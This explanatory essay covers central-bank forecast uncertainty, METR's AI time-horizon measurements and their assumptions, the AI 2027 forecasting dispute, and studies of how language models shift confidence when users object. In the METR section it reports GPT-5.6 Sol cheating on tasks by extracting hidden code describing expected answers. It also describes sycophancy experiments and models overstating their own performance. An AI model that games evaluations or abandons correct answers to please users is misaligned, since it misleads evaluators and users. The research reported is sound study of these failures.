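In his speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets UK interest rates, defends the central forecast and the fan chart. He argues that scenarios can't provide a baseline probability distribution, and that economists have to build each one as a departure from some central case. If the Bank doesn't publish that case, other people will guess it, and many will assume that the middle scenario is the most likely. He adds that removing the fan chart doesn't remove the uncertainty.

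Taylor also points out that the three scenarios change energy prices and knock-on effects together, so readers can't tell how much each one contributes. When he plots all nine combinations, energy prices account for most of the differences in the first year, while knock-on effects matter more in the second and third. The forecast the Bank would traditionally have published lies between A and B.

He accepts that the fan charts had faults. The Bank mixed statistical evidence from past errors with ad hoc judgements, and sometimes got the central path or the balance of risks wrong. It also assumes in its forecasts that energy prices and interest rates will follow the paths implied by financial markets. Much of its largest error in 2022 came from the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. A wider fan could have allowed for such an error, but only a scenario would have identified energy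 prices as the risk to watch.

The Bank has since gone back to using both scenarios and a central projection, which returned in July 2026. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November adds two scenarios to the central projection, one with higher energy prices and stronger knock-on effects and the other with weaker demand. The central projection now has inflation reaching about 5% by the middle of 2027, well above the peaks in scenarios A and B but below the peak in C. In June, Taylor had described A and B as reasonably central and reported that the Bank expected a peak of 3.25% later in the year, but inflation had reached 3.5% by September.

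Scenario C was therefore a useful warning, although a wide enough fan chart might also have included 5%. We can't tell from the scenarios which approach was better, because the Bank did not say in April how likely each scenario was. Taylor suggests giving the public some guidance on these probabilities. That would turn the scenarios into a mixture forecast, and economists could eventually check whether the Bank had given the bad scenarios too low a probability.

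## How much do forecasts of AI progress depend on their assumptions?

Forecasts of AI progress depend on assumptions both in measuring what today's systems can do and in projecting how fast this will change. A well-documented example is the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Forecasters use it to predict when AI systems will be able to do months of human work.

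### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, so the time horizon is not how long the model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR tracks the results.

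METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. Where it can, METR pays skilled professionals to do a task and averages their times. Otherwise a researcher estimates the length. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in which the odds of success depend on the task's length t:

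odds of success = (h / t)ᵝ.

When the task length t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6. On this curve, the model has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has no data on the lengths at which the model would nearly always fail.

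METR calculates a 95% interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing random samples from its own data, with repeats allowed. Many times over, it draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. The interval contains the middle 95% of these horizons. For Opus 4.6, it runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The upper limit is especially uncertain because the model solved some of the hardest tasks.

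This interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. But every repetition uses the same type of curve and the same task lengths, so the interval doesn't reflect possible errors in either.

### Other reasonable choices mostly lower the estimate

In March 2026 METR published a review of these assumptions, shortly after finding a mistake in its own method. A penalty in the fitting procedure had made the curves too shallow, and removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gives that model's original estimate as 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98. The correction lowered the estimate and both ends of the interval. It also made the interval slightly narrower in proportion, with the top falling from 16 times the bottom to 13 times. Because METR knew exactly what was wrong, the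 challenge lowered the estimate without making it less certain.

The choice of curve is harder to settle. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Because the fit heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong, a few such failures flatten the whole curve and push the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR demonstrated this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

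METR tried eleven other ways to fit the data, and for recent models the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. To compare them, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family. The most accurate was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours. Several others, including METR's usual curve, were almost as accurate.

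The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a model on them. Using only the private tasks changes most models' horizons by 5–10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Almost all of the difference comes from a few research-engineering tasks that involve optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so the private-only figure is not clearly the better one.

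METR is least sure about errors in the task lengths. It calculates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. METR has likely overestimated the lengths of the tasks it lists as longest, so a model that completes a "20-hour" task may have done only 10 hours of work. To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. But adding the same amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, so METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

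| Assumption changed | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Same slope and noise correction | 7 h 51 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

These two adjustments partly correct the same distortion, so a forecaster can't multiply their effects together. The common slope lowers the estimate by about 30% and the noise correction lowers it by 36%, which would give 5.3 hours if they were independent. Applying both actually gives almost 8 hours.

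Every figure in the table is lower than the published estimate but inside the published interval. Only the most extreme noise correction, a 60% reduction, would put the estimate outside it, at 4.8 hours. METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates within intervals that were already very wide, and that task selection is still the largest source of uncertainty.

If the review shows that most defensible choices give 7 to 9 hours, 12 hours is probably too high as a central estimate, even though the interval contains all of these figures. Stretching the interval in both directions would not correct that error. The added uncertainty would also widen the interval only slightly, because variances add and the new one is small compared with the existing one. The interval from 5 to 66 hours corresponds to a standard deviation of about a factor of 1.9. An independent uncertainty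 of a factor of 1.35 from the curve and the noise would raise this only to about 2.1.

### How to score a model that cheats

One assumption had a far larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested using the same basic set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also tried two alternatives:

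| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Both alternatives give estimates outside the 5–40 hour interval. Bootstrapping could not have revealed this, because every sample it drew used the same rule for handling cheating.

A model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure tends to understate what the model can do, and counting every one as a success tends to overstate it. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

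METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a sensible way to assess the model's risks, but that judgement is not evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed the trend in making it.

The number of disputed assumptions is a poor guide to how much to widen a forecast. Several disputed choices for Opus 4.6 mostly moved the estimate by a few hours, while a single choice for GPT-5.6 Sol changed it by a factor of more than 20. METR's three separate results are more useful than their average would be, because readers who want to know what the model can do without cheating need a different figure from those who want to know what it might achieve by any means.

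### Projecting the trend

A forecast of AI progress also needs a growth rate. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gives doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The differences come from where the trend line starts. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and assumes that one of these rates continues:

| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Horizon of one working month (167 hours) | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
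|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

At the middle rate, lowering the starting horizon by 35% delays each of these dates by less than three months, and moving it from one end of the 5–66 hour interval to the other changes each date by 16 months. Changing the start of the trend, and so its growth rate, moves the working-month date by 13 months and the working-year date by 26, and the gap keeps growing for longer horizons. So the further ahead someone forecasts, the less the dispute over METR's curve matters compared with the dispute over the growth rate.

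A main contributor to METR's original paper makes a similar point in METR's notes on the limits of the measure. He has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but he still trusts the long-run slope because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when they are compared. An error that grows with task length would not cancel out. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so researchers estimated them. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

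Choosing a start date means judging what caused the recent speed-up. *METR Time Horizons* puts current growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Forecasters would use the 89-day figure if they expect the cause to last, or a longer one for later years if they expect it to fade. The record so far can't show which expectation is right.

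Equal multiples of task length may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. The flat range weakens the case for treating growth before 2025 as a steady rate, because AI systems crossed most of that range between GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1, which had reached about 40 minutes by December 2024. It doesn't explain the rapid growth since then, which took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises faster.

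The data also don't determine the shape of the trend. Four trajectories fit METR's results up to December 2025 about equally well, with Brier scores of 0.067. One is a steady exponential, two grow faster than exponentially, and one levels off. The last almost never reaches a time horizon of a month, while the other three eventually exceed any horizon.

METR defends the steady exponential because it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison doesn't rule out a mild acceleration. METR also explains that a levelling-off is hard to forecast because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. A forecaster who wants a single distribution has to average over these trajectories, using weights that come mostly from judgement.

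### The dispute over AI 2027

The shape of the trend was central to a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025. It describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, which its authors considered plausible but earlier than their median forecasts. An accompanying model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

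One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. It started at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of about 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling and 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

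As n grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value.

The two forecasters also disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Eli Lifland 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, the central values give these times, before any allowance for AI speeding up its own development:

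| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which a computational physicist published under the name titotal in June 2025, objected that the forecasters had assigned no uncertainty to the 15 minutes or the 10%. When a reader changed the model's starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. This is possible because, by the formula, the roughly 36 extra doublings would delay a 10-year horizon by only 8 months on the faster curve, compared with 13 years under steady doubling.

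titotal also found little support for that curve. One of the forecasters' arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if so, the older models were ready earlier than their release dates suggest, which makes true progress slower than it looks. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

His update of 8 June had already replaced the fixed 10% with a range. The faster curve reaches infinity after 90 months at 5% and after 30 months at 15%. A range centred on 10% therefore widens the forecast, mostly towards later dates, but leaves the curve's median close to 45 months. To move the median much later, the forecasters would have had to centre the range on a lower figure or give the faster curve a probability below 40%. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an outsider who tried setting that probability to about zero because the curve looked suspicious.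 The documented change to the 10% thus mainly widened the forecast, while titotal's deeper objection, to the model's structure, called for shifting it.

Lifland replied that the model was still the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it opened the group's reasoning to criticism. These are good reasons to publish a model, but they don't show that its range is wide enough. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match to past data. This objection has some merit, because several trajectories match the past equally well. But for the same reason, the 10% needs support from something other than past data. The main conceptual argument, that an AI able to do any task would have an infinite horizon, doesn't imply any particular rate of acceleration.

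The AI Futures Project has since built a new model with a similar parameter for how the difficulty of each doubling changes. According to METR's notes, changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it. A single date from such a model therefore mostly reflects the value chosen for this parameter.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

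METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success, so forecasters must also assume how well results on them carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 to estimate that their AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

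Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while someone who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. If the remaining gap is constant, it delays a forecast without changing its slope. For a factor of 33, the delay is about five doublings, or less than two years at 131 days per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's measured horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A growing gap would undermine a long-range forecast much more than a constant one would, but four months of data from one company is a short record.

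In November 2026 METR released results from a new set of tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Longer tasks can make the upper end of METR's intervals more precise, but they can't by themselves justify extending the trend to work where success is hard to check.

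Forecasts of accelerating growth also assume that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this inside the company. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. He adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. If they are right, growth could slow when spending does. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outside forecasters can take METR's judgement into account, but they can't check how strongly that evidence supports AI as the main cause.

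## How do language models change their confidence when contradicted?

When a critic challenged the *AI 2027* model, the forecasters could check each objection and decide which assumptions to change. People also ask language models for forecasts and other judgements, and often object to the answers. A language model's confidence should change only as much as the objection justifies, but in most experiments it changes by the wrong amount.

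These experiments mostly measure the probability a model gives to a single answer, not the width of a distribution. On a question with two possible answers, a model that moves from 80% to 50% has become less certain, while one that moves from 80% to 20% is as certain as before, but of the other answer. The results therefore show whether a model overreacts to an objection, but not whether it would widen a forecast range for inflation or a river's peak by the right amount.

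### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three main ways. The first uses token probabilities. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so on a multiple-choice question a researcher can read the probabilities of "a" and "b" directly. These probabilities are often too extreme. One correction, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen so that the corrected probabilities match how often the model is right. With two options and a constant of 3.3, for example, 99% becomes 80%.

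The second way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which is possible even when a company keeps the token probabilities private. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) treats such reports as the true test of whether a model can judge its own confidence. But the numbers can be nearly useless. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, every model tested stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 whether its answer was right or wrong. Token probabilities were more informative, because correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to have a probability above 80%.

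The third way is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* points out that this measures only the model's consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong.

Researchers often compare confidence with accuracy using the expected calibration error. They group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is always 90% confident and right 70% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

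Models are often miscalibrated before anyone objects. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that recent models were overconfident on average, as people are. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and clearly underconfident on easy ones. Losing the same amount of confidence after an objection could therefore improve a model's calibration on hard questions and worsen it on easy ones.

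### Advice with a known accuracy

To judge whether a model overreacts to an objection, a researcher needs to know how much weight the objection deserves. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by telling the model how accurate its adviser was.

In one experiment, a model first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Its confidence was measured from the token probabilities. A second prompt told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same option, the opposite option, or an undisclosed option. This adviser was fictitious. The prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and the model then gave a final answer.

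The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on 2,000 questions in 36 versions each. Kumaran and colleagues compared its final confidence in its first answer with the result of Bayesian updating. If the adviser has accuracy r, then

new odds = old odds × (1 − r) / r after opposing advice

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r) after supporting advice.

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, on average, after opposing advice and 1.10 times as much after supporting advice. Suppose Gemma is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its odds should fall from 4 to about 1.7, or a probability of 63%, so it should keep its answer. A change 2.58 times as large would lower its confidence to 37%, and it would switch. If the adviser agreed instead, Gemma's confidence should rise to 90%, and a change 1.10 times as large would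 raise it to 91%.

Gemma also changed its answer when the advice was unreliable. If an adviser is right 60% of the time, a model that is more than 60% sure should keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched more than half the time with such an adviser unless it had started out at least 92% sure. Even when the adviser was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma had to start out at least 77% sure to keep its answer at least half the time.

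### The effect of the model's own answer

Gemma changed its answer much less often when the prompt showed its first answer. Across all kinds of advice, the share of changed answers fell from 32.5% to 13.1%. When the advice opposed its first answer, the share fell from 85.0% to 39.2%.

The following figures show Gemma's confidence in its first answer minus the Bayesian value, with positive numbers for overconfidence:

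| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Supporting | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When the model received no advice, seeing its own earlier answer gave it no new information but still left it overconfident by 0.21. Earlier answers stay visible in an ordinary chat, so the model can both favor its first answer and give opposing advice too much weight. After opposing advice, these two errors roughly offset each other on average, leaving Gemma slightly too attached to its first answer. But when Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing that answer, they found that the model still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it deserved. Even when the average error is near zero, the model can keep some answers it should have given up and give up others it should have kept.

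They then ruled out some simple explanations for the boost. To test whether the model was just copying the visible answer, they gave it an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, the boost disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer about as often as when the answer was hidden.

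Other models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

The Bayesian benchmark assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. According to the prompt, both had trained on the same dataset, so they might make some of the same mistakes. Agreement would then be weaker evidence than the formula implies, and the right response to disagreement would depend on how the mistakes overlap. This makes the exact figure of 2.58 less certain, but it can't easily explain why the model so often followed an adviser that was no better than chance.

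Kumaran and colleagues also found the attachment to a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight, but the researchers could not test this in o1-preview because its token probabilities were unavailable. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. Their later version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, has the same two main findings and extends them from factual questions to reasoning tasks.

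### Confidence in the new answer

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, was overconfident when challenged. They asked it trivia questions and then sent messages that tried to persuade it to change its answer. They measured confidence by sequence likelihood, an average of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer.

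On the TriviaQA dataset, the model's calibration error rose from 6.4% to 26.4% after one persuasive message. The model changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but it was confident in its new answers. On average across three datasets, it had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23.7% of the conversations in which its confidence rose. The error also rose in two other small models, from 24.1% to 33.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 10.2% to 15.5% in Gemma 2 9B.

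Both findings can be true because they are about different answers. Kumaran and colleagues tracked confidence in the model's first answer, even if the model later gave it up. Zhang and colleagues tracked confidence in whichever answer the model gave at each turn. In the example with the 70% adviser, the second option should have a probability of 37%, but the model would give it 63%. The model would then be underconfident in its old answer and overconfident in its new one by the same amount.

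This symmetry is exact only with two options, and Zhang and colleagues used open-ended questions. They also compared confidence with the correct answers rather than with a Bayesian benchmark, and their persuasive messages had no stated accuracy. But in both experiments, the model could switch to a new answer with more confidence than the evidence justified.

### Which part of an objection matters

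A user who objects to an answer often both says it is wrong and suggests another. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated these by sending different follow-ups to the same first answers. Qwen2.5 7B initially got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong.

| User's follow-up | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
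| Says the answer is wrong, without an alternative | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer | 57 | 10 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |

An objection that comes with no argument or evidence should usually not change a forecast. In response to such objections, however, the model changed 60% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 15% of its mistakes, so its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%.

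The model often changed its answer when the user suggested another, whether or not the suggestion was correct. It corrected 70% of its mistakes when the user stated the right answer, and gave up 65% of its correct answers when the user stated a wrong one. A change of answer is therefore weak evidence that the user is right. The main pattern held across the other small models that Tran tested. In nearly all the comparisons he kept, models corrected at least four times as many errors when the user stated the correct answer as when the user asked again or agreed.

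Tran also measured confidence in several ways on the same conversations. One method, called P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability it gives to "true". After the user argued for a wrong answer, the three main measures of confidence changed as follows:

| Measure | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 23% | 41% |
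| Stated confidence | 50% | 38% |
| P(True) | 22% | 20% |

The model underestimated its own accuracy, so the smaller error for stated confidence does not mean that it had learned to judge itself. Its average stated confidence was 28% when it was right 59% of the time, and then 10% when it was right 44% of the time. Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result with the same model and dataset: the error in stated confidence rose from 44% to 58%. The two experiments used different persuasive messages, so results for stated confidence may depend heavily on the wording.

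P(True) was the most useful measure for spotting answers that the model should not have changed. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True) fell by an average of 0.85. An application could use a drop like this as a warning, although Tran tested this on only one model. Most of his analysis was exploratory. In his first preregistered study, he predicted that stated confidence would rise under persuasion, but it fell by 17 percentage points.

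### What a stated confidence measures

Stated confidence may also differ from the other measures because it reflects something besides the chance of being correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence rating. In a separate step, the models chose whether to show that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

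He measured how well confidence predicted whether an answer was correct and whether the model later committed to it. The score for correctness is the chance that a random right answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one. The score for commitment is the chance that a random answer the model committed to had higher confidence than a random one it withheld. Guessing scores 0.5 on both. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for commitment than for correctness. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero.

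Part of this gap could arise if a model withholds every answer below a certain confidence. That confidence would then predict its choice perfectly, even if it were an imperfect estimate of correctness. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median score of 0.64, but its score for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance.

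This suggests that a stated confidence of 90% partly reflects how willing the model is to defend its answer. The test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about whether its answer is correct. That is less plausible for reasoning models, whose uncertainty may be spread over many steps and whose stated confidence sometimes predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. Kumaran also did not test objections. If his account applies to them, a model might lower its stated confidence because it has become less willing to defend its answer, even without new evidence that the answer is wrong.

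### Is sycophancy the cause?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, even when the user is wrong. Developers often train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Kumaran and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the excessive weight on opposing advice. But sycophancy alone does not explain their results, because a sycophantic model should also give too much weight to supporting advice, and Gemma barely did. Gemma also resisted opposing advice when its own answer was visible.

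In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether training a model to agree harms its calibration. He rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts, penalised it for contradicting them, and gave it a smaller reward for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the model's calibration error was 10.3% after this training, compared with 9.7% for the original model and 9.9% for one trained on correct answers.

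Despite the paper's title, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.38 and p = 0.41). This doesn't show that sycophancy is harmless, because the training was short and the original model had already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. The test questions also didn't include a user's opinion, so they couldn't measure how the model's confidence would change when someone disagreed.

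### Confidence without an objection

Confidence might also drift during a long conversation in which nobody disagrees. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three more recent models to elaborate on their answers over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's and GPT-5.2's did not change significantly.

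This is weak evidence, because each model answered only 15 questions in the conversation test. A third of these had no single correct answer, so it is unclear what the models' confidence should match. In the control test, Harshavardhan asked Gemini the same questions again in fresh sessions, and its calibration error fell from 33% to almost zero by the second attempt, although the model had no memory of the first. The drop is more likely due to a problem with the scoring than to better calibration.

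A model's poor performance should also lower its confidence. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four families of chatbots on tasks that included answering trivia questions, forecasting football games and identifying sketches. Both groups estimated their scores before and after each task. Both tended to be overconfident beforehand, but only the people appeared able to correct their estimates afterwards.

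The worst case was Gemini on the sketches. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University article by Bittel, reports that Gemini predicted it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.4. Other models did better, and Claude Sonnet tended to be less overconfident than the rest. Cash described a typical person as predicting 18 correct answers, getting 15, and then estimating 16.

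### Forecasts and newer models

Most of these experiments used questions that already had answers, and many of them used small or old models.

| Work | Models | Tested objections or opposing advice? |
|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-4o, o1-preview, DeepSeek 7B | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Yes |
| Tran | Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi models, mostly with 3 to 14 billion parameters | Yes |
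| Kumaran | Gemma 3 and 4, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120b | No |
| Harshavardhan | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 | No |
| Sahoo | Qwen3-8B | No |
| Cash and colleagues | Versions of ChatGPT, Bard/Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku | No |

None of the three experiments on objections used a leading model from 2026. Newer models may react differently, because developers have changed their training methods and many models now reason at length before answering. The figure of 2.58 describes one small model in one kind of test, so it is not a sound basis for correcting the confidence of a current chatbot.

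There is even less evidence on forecasting. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, a poster by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), reported that ChatGPT was well calibrated when it predicted American football games, while Google's Bard was marginally overconfident and people were slightly underconfident. All three were poor at telling which of their predictions were more likely to be right. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, a post by Schwarz (2026) on the FutureSearch company blog, describes excessive caution as a failure in forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6 and other AI systems, and says that training against overconfidence might contribute to it.

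His examples are a reason not to assume that every model needs to be less confident. But he calls them rare, and they concern a model's initial forecast, not its response to a critic. To test that response directly, researchers could give a model a forecast question, record its full distribution, and then present objections of known reliability. They could check whether the distribution widened by the right amount, and later score it against the outcome.

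### Correcting the confidence

Zhang and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train MTCal, a small separate neural network that uses the model's internal state at each turn to estimate the chance that the model's current answer is correct. MTCal is trained to match the actual accuracy of answers with similar confidence at the same turn. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, its calibration error after persuasion was 2.3%, compared with 26.4% for sequence likelihood. The error stayed below 10% across the three models and three datasets.

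The calibrator corrects the reported confidence but not the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a method called ConfChat, which uses the calibrator's estimates, along with scores from the first turn, to choose the words of later answers. It improved accuracy in conversations where users tried to persuade the model. Both methods need access to the model's internal state, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial chatbots. The calibrator also depends on future objections resembling those in its training data. If it was trained on conversations with users who were usually wrong, its estimates could be very inaccurate for users who are usually right.

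*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* proposes presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it when asking for the model's confidence, which improved calibration by up to 26% without retraining. This reduces the extra confidence a model has in its own answer, but it may not stop the model from overreacting to criticism. Gemma reacted most strongly to opposing advice when its first answer was hidden, so reducing that extra confidence could expose the overreaction.

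Developers can also train a model to state its uncertainty accurately. Ordinary training on questions with known answers often rewards only correctness, so a lucky guess earns the same reward whether the model states 50% or 99%. A proper scoring rule can fix this. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The reward could be

c − (q − c)²,

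which is a point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

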